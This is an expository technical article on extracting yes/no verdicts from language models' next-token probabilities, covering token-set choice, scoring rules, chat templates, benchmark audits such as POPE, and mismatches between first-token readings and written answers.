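# Reading a yes/no verdict from a language model's next-token probabilities

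## What the next-token distribution contains and what can be read from it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. When asked whether a statement is true, the model assigns some probability to "True" and some to "False" before it writes any of its reply. Researchers often read the model's verdict from these probabilities instead of from its reply.

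Benchmark scoring is the simplest use. POPE tests image-reading models with yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compares scoring it from the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" with scoring it from the written reply. In work on confidence estimates, researchers show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability of "True". This score is called p(True), and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tests it on mathematics questions. Automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, also use the method. AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking of chat models, computes its headline win rate from the probabilities of a single output token, as *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out. In interpretability, the study of the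 computations inside a model, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures the verdict by the gap between True and False.

### From text to a distribution

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these units. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with the preceding space attached. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) reports that in Llama 2, "positive" with a space before it is one token, while "Positive" is two. Because capitalization and spacing can change how a word is tokenized, "yes" also has several token variants.

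One run of the text through the network, a forward pass, yields one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_T(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator can choose. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the first token's probability to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens by probability. The usual choice for reading a verdict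 is $T=1$, which leaves the logits unchanged.

A decoder produces text by picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, sampling at $T=1$ picks the first token about 64 times in 100, and greedy decoding picks it every time. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text and the model runs again, so both methods need one forward pass per token written, as *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University lecture course on language processing, notes. Only the draw is random. With the weights, the input and the numerical conditions fixed, a forward pass gives the same distribution each time, though Hydari and Iqbal warn that a hosted service can shift the probabilities slightly from run to run, for example by batching requests differently.

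A single reading of the distribution can replace many sampled replies. Suppose a model answers yes 75% of the time. Estimating that rate from 100 sampled replies gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points and, at 50 tokens a reply, takes 5,000 decoding steps. Reading the distribution takes one forward pass and has no sampling error. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest on detecting false statements about images, reports that the reading was faster than generating and parsing text, and that the time saved allowed the use of a larger model. The reading also removed parse failures and preserved the difference between a weak preference for "True" and a strong one. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar reasons for reading ratings from 0 to 5 off the logits, namely that parsing almost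 never fails and there is no need to ask the same question many times.

Using a single forward pass saves computation but covers only one position, and a reply has many. *TRACE* (2026), which compares the protocols behind common confidence scores, acknowledges that methods based on repeated samples can capture uncertainty that a single decoded answer does not show. The p(True) score also saves less computation when the model judges its own answer, because the model must first generate the answer and then make a further pass to judge it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) adds that this type of score mixes the uncertainty in producing an answer with the uncertainty in judging it.

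### Base models, chat models and the chat template

What the next-token distribution represents depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given only a question, it may well continue with an answer, but a second question would also be plausible. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on requests paired with helpful responses, and developers commonly add reinforcement learning that rewards responses people prefer. Most models the public uses have been through both of these later stages.

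A chat model still continues a sequence of tokens. Software turns the conversation into one text and marks who wrote each message with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message. The markers differ between models, even those tuned from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation shows different markers for two models tuned from Mistral-7B and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

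The end of the template matters most for reading a verdict. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, so the next token is the first token of the answer. If the researcher omits the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead, as Hugging Face cautions, and the probability of "yes" is then the probability that the user would type it next. Some models have no such marker, so the setting that adds it has no effect. The researcher can also begin the reply with an answer stem, such as "The answer is", and read the distribution after it.

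Some researchers omit the chat template. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives instruction-tuned models plain text ending in "Answer:" and reads the next token there, so that the model runs under the same conditions during measurement and intervention. This is sensible for an experiment on a model's internals, but the verdict is a continuation of a document, and the same model might give a different verdict to a user in a chat.

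### The verdict scores

Let $Y$ be the set of tokens that count as yes (or True) and $N$ the set that count as no (or False). At the scored position, the place in the text where the researcher reads the distribution, the yes probability and the no probability are sums over those sets:

$$P_{\text{yes}}=\sum_{t\in Y}p(t),\qquad P_{\text{no}}=\sum_{t\in N}p(t)$$

Three further numbers follow from these two. The answer mass $M$ is how much probability the verdict tokens hold between them, the renormalised verdict probability $R$ is the share of that mass on the yes side, and the verdict log-odds $L$ compare the two sides as a ratio:

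$$M=P_{\text{yes}}+P_{\text{no}},\qquad R=\frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}}+P_{\text{no}}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{no}}}$$

$R$ and $L$ carry the same information, because $R=1/(1+e^{-L})$. Even odds are $R=0.5$ and $L=0$. The log-odds $L$ separate extreme cases more clearly. $R$ values of 0.9999 and 0.999999 look nearly alike, while the matching values of $L$ are 9.2 and 13.8. For this reason, Liu and Zhao (2026) record both numbers and apply all their thresholds to $L$ in *Memory Is a Derivation*, where they ask models whether a stored memory follows from a conversation.

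With exactly one token on each side, the log-odds reduce to a subtraction. Write $S$ for the softmax denominator at $T=1$. Then

$$L=\ln\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}/S}{e^{z_{\text{no}}}/S}=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$$

The denominator cancels, so the score does not depend on the other tokens in the vocabulary. This is convenient because commercial interfaces tend to return log probabilities rather than logits, and the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. It also creates the score's main hazard, which is that the score does not show when other tokens hold nearly all the probability.

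In this invented example, a model has to judge whether a statement is true. The next-token distribution at the start of its reply is as follows.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 |
| True tokens | 0.03 |
| False tokens | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 0.06 |

The yes probability is 0.03 and the no probability is 0.01. The answer mass is therefore 0.04, the renormalised verdict probability $R$ is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, and the log-odds $L$ are ln 3, or 1.10. Another model that put 0.75 on True and 0.25 on False would have the same $R$ and $L$ but an answer mass of 1, so a reader given only the 0.75 could not tell the two models apart.

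The renormalised probability also depends on the temperature, even when the logits stay the same. If each side of the example had a single token, doubling the temperature would halve the log-odds to 0.55 and lower the probability from 0.75 to 0.63, while halving the temperature would raise it to 0.90. A figure like 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the temperature.

### Four questions put to the same numbers

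People use next-token probabilities to find out what a model will output, which of two words it ranks as more likely, how likely its answer is to be right, and what it believes. The same probabilities can be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another.

The 0.75 in the example doesn't show how the model will reply. Under greedy decoding, the reply begins with "The" regardless of that value. Under sampling at $T=1$, 3 replies in 100 open with True, 1 opens with False and 96 open with something else. Those 96 could continue as "The statement is correct" or "The claim is wrong", so the share of replies that end up saying yes could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.9, that set contains only "The", so no reply would open with True or False.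 Villuri and colleagues found that, on some tasks, models used as judges began with something other than a verdict on up to 49% of the items.

The renormalised probability is exactly the right number for the narrower question of which of two words the model prefers. It is the chance of yes given that the next token is a verdict token. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which has models label patients HIGH or LOW risk, describes its normalised score as the relative preference between two permitted responses. Some systems enforce the condition by constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted ones. In the example, a constrained decoder sampling at $T=1$ would write True three times in four, even though the unconstrained model would nearly always begin with "The".

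The two questions have the same answer when a verdict token is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* proves that, in that case, its logit readout matches the word that greedy decoding writes, provided there are no ties and the counted sets include that token. In the example, the most probable token is not a verdict token.

Estimating how likely the model is to be right requires a set of questions with known answers in addition to the distribution. The two standard measures are calibration and AUROC. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so a calibrated model gets 75 right out of 100 answers given at 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where ties count as one half and 0.5 is chance level. A model can do well on either measure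 and badly on the other. A model that gave 0.5 to every statement in a set where half are true would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gave 0.98 to every true statement and 0.95 to every false one would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated.

Which of the two matters depends on the task. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) consider the case where a fixed amount of human review goes to the lowest-scoring answers. Only the order of the scores matters there, so calibration is unnecessary and any strictly increasing transformation leaves the decision unchanged. $R$ and $L$ rank answers identically, so they always have the same AUROC, but the raw yes probability $P_{\text{yes}}$ can have a different one. For example, a statement with 0.03 on True and 0.01 on False ranks below one with 0.40 on True and 0.50 on False by $P_{\text{yes}}$, but above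 it by $R$. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Giovannotti and Gammerman found that renormalising over the two answer tokens ranked Llama 2's answers better than the full-vocabulary probability did, for both pairs of tokens they tried.

There is also evidence for keeping the graded number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the mean of a judge's distribution over ratings did better than the single most probable rating in every setting evaluated. For a yes/no verdict scored 1 and 0, that mean is $R$.

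Belief is the hardest of the four to read from the distribution. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that token probabilities should not be read as a model's estimate of how the world is. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A base model completing a sentence about the toss reproduces how often people write "heads", which also depends on their reporting habits. An instruction-tuned model asked to predict the toss, if trained to predict correctly, should put all its probability on heads, because always predicting the likelier side maximises accuracy. Its probability for "heads" would then be near 1 even if its estimate were 0.6. Wagner and Abend think many published findings of overconfidence confuse these two quantities.

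Wagner and Abend's argument concerns what an ideal model would do under each kind of training. An actual model's token probabilities may still rise and fall with its chance of being right, but that has to be measured. Their argument does mean that a renormalised probability of 0.75 can't be read directly as a belief held with 75% confidence. They would instead have the model write its probability in its answer, though they concede that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated.

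## Choosing the tokens that count as yes and no

All the verdict scores depend on which tokens go into $Y$ and $N$. A rule that uses one token for "yes" and one for "no" can badly misclassify a model's answers. On one set of image questions in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, a rule of this kind counted more than half of a model's "No" answers as yes.

### One word, several tokens

The Llama 2 vocabulary, which several image-reading models share, has eight entries for yes and no, because capitals and leading spaces make separate tokens. Each entry has its own ID number:

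| Form | yes | no |
|---|---|---|
| lower case | 3582 | 1217 |
| capital | 8241 | 3782 |
| leading space, lower case | 4874 | 694 |
| leading space, capital | 3869 | 1939 |

Having separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space shortens the token sequence, because giving every space its own token would nearly double the length of English text. The model learns a separate vector for each form. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared these vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.37 between the two forms of a word. Random pairs of tokens averaged 0.016, and vectors pointing the same way would score 1. The model therefore treats the two forms as related but not interchangeable.

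The end of the prompt largely determines whether the next token starts with a space. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the next token normally includes the space before the word, so " Yes" is likely. If the prompt already ends in a space or a newline, "Yes" is more likely. For example, the prompt template for LLaVA-1.5, an image-reading model built on Llama 2, ends in "ASSISTANT:", and the model answers with " Yes" or " No".

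A model that reads a question in French may well begin its answer with "Oui", so the yes and no sets may need words from other languages. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* looks for words for truth and falsity in other languages as well as English when it picks out parts of a network to study. Such words belong in the sets if the model produces them after the prompt in use.

### Building the sets

The following procedure combines the checks in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* with those of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*.

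1. Produce the exact text the model will read, chat template included, up to the scored position.
2. Append each candidate form to that text and tokenize the whole. The result should begin with the prompt's own tokens, unchanged, and whatever follows them is the candidate's tokens.
3. Keep the forms that add exactly one token.
4. Confirm that no token is in both sets, and count each token once.
5. Run about 100 questions, record the most probable token for each, and add any yes or no form that the sets lack.

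The second step can fail when the prompt ends in a space. If the prompt is "Answer: " and the candidate is "yes", many tokenizers merge the final space into the word, so the prompt's last token disappears from the joined text. Guo and colleagues' program then records no value, which is safer than recording a zero.

The third step matters because a form's first token may also begin other words. If a tokenizer split "Nope" into "N" and "ope", counting "N" as a no would also count the start of "Never" and "Nine".

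Tokenizing the candidate words without the prompt can select the wrong first tokens, because some tokenizers then put the same space marker in front of every word. Guo and colleagues measured the resulting error in a task where models chose among the numbers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Phi-3-mini, the options' total first-token probability came out at about 0.00000001 when they were tokenized alone. When they were tokenized after the prompt, their total was 0.93, and one of them was the most probable token on all 16 items. On Mistral-7B, tokenizing the options alone gave a total that was too high, 0.45 instead of 0.000004, because it measured the probability of a bare space marker.

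### Options that start with the same token

Even with the right prompt, different answers can share a first token. Guo and colleagues found an example in G-Eval, a prompt for grading summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt ends in "- Coherence:" with no space after it, and on Qwen3-4B the five digits had a combined probability of only 0.0000126. Adding a space to the front of each option raised the total to 0.994.

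Putting a space before each digit does not fix the problem, because the model's vocabulary has no single token for a space followed by a digit. " 4" is a space token and then "4", so all five options began with the same token, and the 0.994 was the probability that the model would write a space next. Every grade therefore got the same score on each of the seven models tested, and a correlation with human ratings could not be computed. Putting the space in the prompt and scoring each option's full token sequence made the grades distinguishable again, although agreement with the human ratings rose in some cases and fell in others.

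A program that adds up the probabilities of options with the same first token can count that token's probability once per option, giving a total above 1. In another of Guo and colleagues' measurements, five such options appeared to have a total probability of 4.985, when the true figure was 0.997.

Yes and no are safer than digits or bracketed letters. Across 11 models with seven vocabularies, " yes" and " no" always started with different tokens, while " (A)" and " (B)" always started with the same one. A shared first token can affect p(True) prompts that label the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", depending on the spacing and the vocabulary. On three Qwen3 models, "(A" and "(B" without a leading space are different tokens, so Guo and colleagues could compare them directly. Where the labels share a first token, the researcher can end the answer stem with the opening bracket and compare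 "A" with "B".

### Maximum, sum or mean

Once each side has several tokens, the researcher needs a rule for combining them. Three are in use:

$$L_{\max}=\max_{t\in Y}z_t-\max_{t\in N}z_t,\qquad L_{\text{sum}}=\ln\frac{\sum_{t\in Y}p(t)}{\sum_{t\in N}p(t)},\qquad L_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}z_t-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}z_t$$

Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.20, "yes" has 0.18, and the only no form has 0.30. The maximum rule compares 0.20 with 0.30 and gives a verdict of no, while the sum rule compares 0.38 with 0.30 and gives a verdict of yes.

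Both rules are correct, but for different decoding methods. The maximum rule correctly predicts that greedy decoding would write the no token, which is the most probable of the three (assuming no token outside the sets is more probable). The sum rule matches sampling at $T=1$, which would open with yes 38% of the time and with no 30% of the time. Only the sum rule gives $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ as defined earlier.

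Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) needed the model's probability of answering yes for *ALMANACS*, a benchmark that tests whether explanations help predict a model's answers, so they summed the probabilities of yes-like tokens and of no-like tokens, then renormalised. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* argues for using the maximum instead, in order to recover the greedy answer. It also argues that a sum gives weight to forms the model never samples, but this objection is weak because a form with almost no probability adds almost nothing to the sum.

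The objection does apply to the mean of logits. In the example, the mean rule gives log-odds of −0.46. Adding a third yes form with probability 0.0001 lowers this to −2.97 but barely changes the other two results. The mean rule depends heavily on the list because it averages the logits of all the listed tokens, however rare they are. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses it for its verdict margin, where it is convenient for tracing what a network component does. Each component adds a fixed amount to each token's logit (before a final rescaling step), and averaging keeps those effects additive. However, the mean is a poor guide to what the model will output.

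The maximum and sum rules can give different verdicts only when the log-odds are near zero. With at most $k$ tokens on each side, a side's sum is at least its largest probability and at most $k$ times that, so the two rules' log-odds differ by no more than $\ln k$. With four tokens on each side, this limit is about 1.39, so both rules give the same verdict on any question where the maximum rule's log-odds are beyond ±1.39.

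In a run of LLaVA-1.5 on the hardest POPE questions, the two maxima were closer on average when the answer was wrong. The average gap was 0.70 for wrong yes answers and 0.96 for wrong no answers, compared with 2.07 for correct yes answers and 1.48 for correct no answers. The choice of rule could therefore change many of the wrong verdicts.

Temperature can also change the sum rule's verdict, even though it does not change the order of individual tokens. Halving the temperature squares every probability and then rescales them all by the same factor. In the example, the yes side becomes 0.040 + 0.032 = 0.072 and the no side 0.090 before rescaling, so the verdict changes from yes to no.

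### The POPE audit

Half of POPE's questions ask about an object that is in the picture. The benchmark's three splits of 3,000 questions differ in their absent objects. One uses randomly chosen objects, one uses objects that are common in the image collection, and the adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a scene with a snowboard.

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* began as an attempt to reproduce a published result. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored an F1 of 0.822 on the adversarial split, above the published baselines of 0.735, 0.793 and 0.810 for the same model. (F1 combines precision, the share of yes verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true yes cases that get a yes.) The paper therefore compares two readouts of the same model on the same questions. The two-token rule compares the logits of "yes" and "no", in lower case and without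 a space. The eight-token rule compares the highest logit among all the yes forms in the table above with the highest among all the no forms.

Under greedy decoding, the model opened with " Yes" on 3,893 questions and with " No" on the other 5,107. It never generated either token that the two-token rule compares.

On the adversarial split, the two-token rule scored an F1 of 0.7608 and the eight-token rule 0.8221. The two-token rule read every "Yes" correctly but misread 924 of the 1,644 "No" answers as yes. The model had been right in 660 of those cases, which became false positives, and the other 264 became correct by accident. Compared with the model's own answers, the two-token rule raised the share of yes verdicts from 45% to 76% and recall from 0.783 to 0.959, but lowered precision from 0.866 to 0.631.

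F1 understates the loss because it doesn't count correct "no" answers. Accuracy, calculated from the audit's counts, is 83.1% under the eight-token rule and 69.9% under the two-token rule, a drop of 13 points compared with 6 for F1. F1 fell less on the other splits, from 0.850 to 0.796 on the popular objects and from 0.871 to 0.840 on the random ones.

Copying the eight token IDs to another model can be worse than using too few. The audit ran four more image-reading models and compared the copied IDs with IDs taken from each model's own tokenizer, and with a program that searches the written reply for "yes" or "no". These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

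| Model | Two copied IDs | Eight copied IDs | Model's own IDs | Reply text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |

The first two models have different vocabularies from Llama's, so the eight copied token IDs stand for unrelated tokens, and the comparison gave the same answer on almost every question. Always answering no finds no positive cases and scores 0, while always answering yes scores 0.667 on a balanced set. The 0.667 is more misleading because it could be mistaken for the score of a weak model. The last two models share Llama's vocabulary, so the copied IDs worked.

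Reading the verdict from the reply text instead of the probabilities can also fail. The text recovered from InstructBLIP did not begin with the answer, so a search for the first "yes" or "no" found one in the wrong place.

The audit's script looks up each model's token IDs by tokenizing the words alone. On LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, this split the forms with a leading space into two tokens, and the script dropped them. Dropping them did no harm, because the model wrote only forms that remained in the sets on the 500 questions checked. Guo and colleagues tokenized the words after the prompt and found that " yes" and " no" kept distinct first tokens on another Mistral model.

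The main audit shows that the error is possible and large, but not that any of the published methods made it. Five of the six papers surveyed report an improvement on the adversarial split smaller than the 6.13 points of F1 by which the readout alone can change the score. A one-line statement of the readout would have shown whether each paper was affected, but none of the six includes one. Some may have parsed text, in which case the problem does not apply to them. The audit also covers only one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to fit a small graphics card, and the size of the shift may differ at full precision.

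### Whether the space belongs with the answer

The two-token rule failed because its tokens did not match the end of the prompt. A researcher can make them match either by ending the prompt in "Answer:" and reading " A", with a leading space, or by ending it in "Answer: " and reading "A". Published papers use both methods.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two on multiple-choice questions with 15 models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, every model scored higher when the space belonged to the answer token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13. Most gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 82.3% to 82.6%. Even so, Qwen 2.5 72B overtook Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for first place. The largest reported gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible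 continuation of a passage.

Calibration usually improved too. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

The tokenizer normally produces " A" after "Answer:", and this seems to matter more than matching the token the model has just seen in the list of choices. That match is a reasonable argument for reading "A", since the listed letters usually have no space before them. The advantage of " A" held in five other languages, but it shrank to an insignificant half a point when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering. It vanished with numbered choices because " 1" splits into a space and a "1", so both methods read the same token.

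These results concern letters, but Hamilton and Mimno tested formats that included True and False, which are closer to yes and no. They forced eight models to answer in a fixed format and correlated the answers with human labels on four tasks, two on text similarity and two on yes/no detection. Allowing tokens with a leading space helped the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models but did little for Phi. Starting the reply on a new line had a similar effect, and once the reply started that way, allowing the leading space no longer made a reliable difference.

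Frequency in training text is a plausible reason. In a large sample of web text, forms with a leading space were about 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as the same forms without one under the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers, but only 1.66 times as common under Phi's. Hamilton and Mimno say they haven't shown that this is the cause.

The same experiment found that answers given as a number between 0 and 1 agreed best with people's labels for six of the eight models. For the four smaller models, the average correlation was 0.51 for these numbers and 0.27 for binary answers. Two of the tasks had graded labels, which a next-token score can match but a written "True" or "False" cannot, so these results are weaker evidence against yes/no questions than they seem.

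### The same questions under four readouts

*RAMP* (Zeng, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) separates two changes that are easy to confuse, counting different tokens and asking a different question. It tests four readouts on small image-reading models, using 500 adversarial POPE questions. The first readout compares the plain lower-case "yes" and "no". The second keeps the same prompt but takes the maximum over all single-token forms of each word. The other two change the prompt to list the choices as A and B, and read the letters instead. The table gives accuracy in percent.

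| Model | Plain yes/no | All forms | A = yes, B = no | A = no, B = yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Adding forms raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered TinyLLaVA's by four points. The drop does not show that the plain tokens were the right ones to count, because when the model's most probable token is among the added forms, the maximum rule reproduces its greedy answer. The lower accuracy is then that of the model's written answers. TinyLLaVA wrongly wrote "Yes" to a question about a chair that was not in the picture. Its renormalised probability of yes was 0.54 with the plain tokens and 0.79 with all forms.

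The token sets should therefore be based on the tokens the model produces after the prompt. Choosing the sets that give the highest accuracy on the test questions fits the readout to those questions, so its accuracy no longer reflects the model's own answers.

The letter readouts hurt the two smaller models much more. In an earlier run of SmolVLM-256M, swapping the meanings of A and B changed the verdict on 401 of 500 questions, which is what would happen if the model mostly picked the same letter regardless of its meaning. Qwen2.5-VL changed its verdict on only 7 of the 487 questions that could be compared. Calibration worsened along with accuracy, with SmolVLM-256M's expected calibration error rising from 0.22 with plain yes/no to 0.41 with letters.

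Two readouts can have similar accuracy and still give different verdicts on many questions. When Zeng and colleagues switched from plain yes/no to letters on 104 yes/no questions about charts, a larger SmolVLM model gained 40 correct answers and lost 39. The verdict changed on about three quarters of the questions, but accuracy barely moved and stayed close to chance. A comparison of readouts therefore has to compare their verdicts question by question.

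## Checking that the answer is at the position being read

A researcher can count the right tokens but read their probabilities at the wrong position. They can compute the verdict scores even when the model is not about to write yes or no, as in the earlier example where "The" had a probability of 0.90.

A model's reply can begin with something other than the verdict. Chat models often begin with a preamble such as "Sure" or "Based on the passage", and on a sensitive topic they may begin with a refusal. Some models start with a space, a newline or a label such as "Answer:". If the prompt quotes another question, the model may answer that one first. Comparing only the probabilities of yes and no hides all of these cases.

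### First tokens compared with written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often six chat models' first-token choices differed from their written choices on multiple-choice questions. They called the share of questions on which the two differ the mismatch rate. The first-token choice is the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply, and the written choice is the option the model gives in its text. String matching identified only 55% of the written choices correctly on opinion-survey questions, so they trained a classifier on replies they had labelled by hand, which identified 99% correctly.

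These are the results, in percentages, on the MMLU exam questions, where the models were instructed to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
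| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Comparing accuracies misses much of the disagreement. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave different answers on 15% of the questions, but the two accuracies differ by less than a percentage point because the errors nearly cancelled.

On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%. This model refused about half the questions, and comparing letter probabilities records most refusals as opinions. Refusals did not account for all of the mismatch. Telling the models to start with a letter lowered the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" usually worked less well than this instruction, and the sample's answer partly carried over into the letter probabilities. With the sample in the prompt, the first-token reading of Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the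 instruction to start with a letter, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

A mismatch between the first-token choice and the written answer doesn't show which is better. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how stable each was under typos, swapped words and reordered options. They measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when a model gives the same answer every time. For Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, reordering the options gave an entropy of 0.87 for the first-token choice and 0.56 for the written answer. For Mistral 7B v0.2, where the two usually agreed, both figures were 0.52. Gemma 7B's written answers were also more accurate on MMLU, at 50.8% against 30.2%. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers depended less on the order of the options than first-token choices did,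 even when the first-token choices were corrected with PriDe, which adjusts for a model's preference for particular letters.

Part of the trouble was the position being read. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities at Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. This made the readings slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. A fixed offset helps only if the model begins the same way every time, and it doesn't help when the model refuses to answer.

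These figures are for letter answers from models released in 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model's yes/no reading will fail. The range across models is more useful than any one rate. Under the same instruction, mismatch ran from 9% to 57%, so a researcher who has not measured it can't assume it is near 9%. Villuri and colleagues' results for judges show that the problem persists in newer models.

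According to Guo and colleagues, a later paper, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti and colleagues, 2025), counted how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the options, and fixed positions where it wasn't by starting the reply for the model. Guo and colleagues then traced the cause of one prompt's severe failure.

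### A forecast that began with the answer to another question

In their task, one model compresses a reading-exam passage into a short note, and a second model, the reader, answers a multiple-choice question about the passage from the note alone. The last step is to forecast how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. The forecasting prompt contains the note and the question, and the permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question keeps its own last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D.", and the request for a forecast comes after it.

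Many models answered the quoted question. In one example from Qwen3-4B, "A" had a probability of almost exactly 1 at the start of the reply, and the five numbers together had about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the model wrote freely, it produced "A" and then its forecast, "50", on the next line, after the position being read. A program comparing only the five numbers would still have returned a forecast, computed from that 5 × 10⁻¹² of probability.

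The note in that example stated the correct answer, so the model might have been copying it. Guo and colleagues checked this with 60 notes about unrelated passages, which gave no answer to copy. A letter was still the most probable token for 58 of them.

They then ran nine models on 64 questions with one fixed note. The answer mass in this table is the total probability of the numbers' first tokens. The last column gives this mass after the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

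| Model | Median answer mass | Questions (of 64) with "A" to "D" most probable | Median mass with stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 63 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 61 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 62 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0038 | 35 | 0.999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.00058 | 63 | 0.933 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 46 | 0.888 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00011 | 0 | 0.532 |
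| Llama-3-8B | 0.00026 | 49 | 0.994 |

The 49 for Llama-3-8B has a different explanation from the others. The model was writing a preamble, and its "A" was the article in replies such as "A clever question!". Only the text after the "A" distinguishes the article from an answer.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted parts of the prompt. When they deleted the instruction in the quoted question's last line, no letter led on any of the 64 questions for Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and the median mass on the numbers rose to nearly 1. For SmolLM2, the number of questions on which a letter led fell from 46 to 1. Deleting the lettered choices but keeping the instruction had much less effect, and a letter still led on 67% to 89% of the questions for the three Qwen3 models. The instruction was therefore the main cause. Phi-3-mini was the exception, because a letter still led on half the questions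 without the instruction until they deleted the choices too.

Models also followed other instructions at the end of the quoted question. When the instruction was to translate the passage into French, six of seven models did so, on 22% to 97% of the questions. The quoted instruction and the real one are in the same user message, which may be why the models followed the quoted one.

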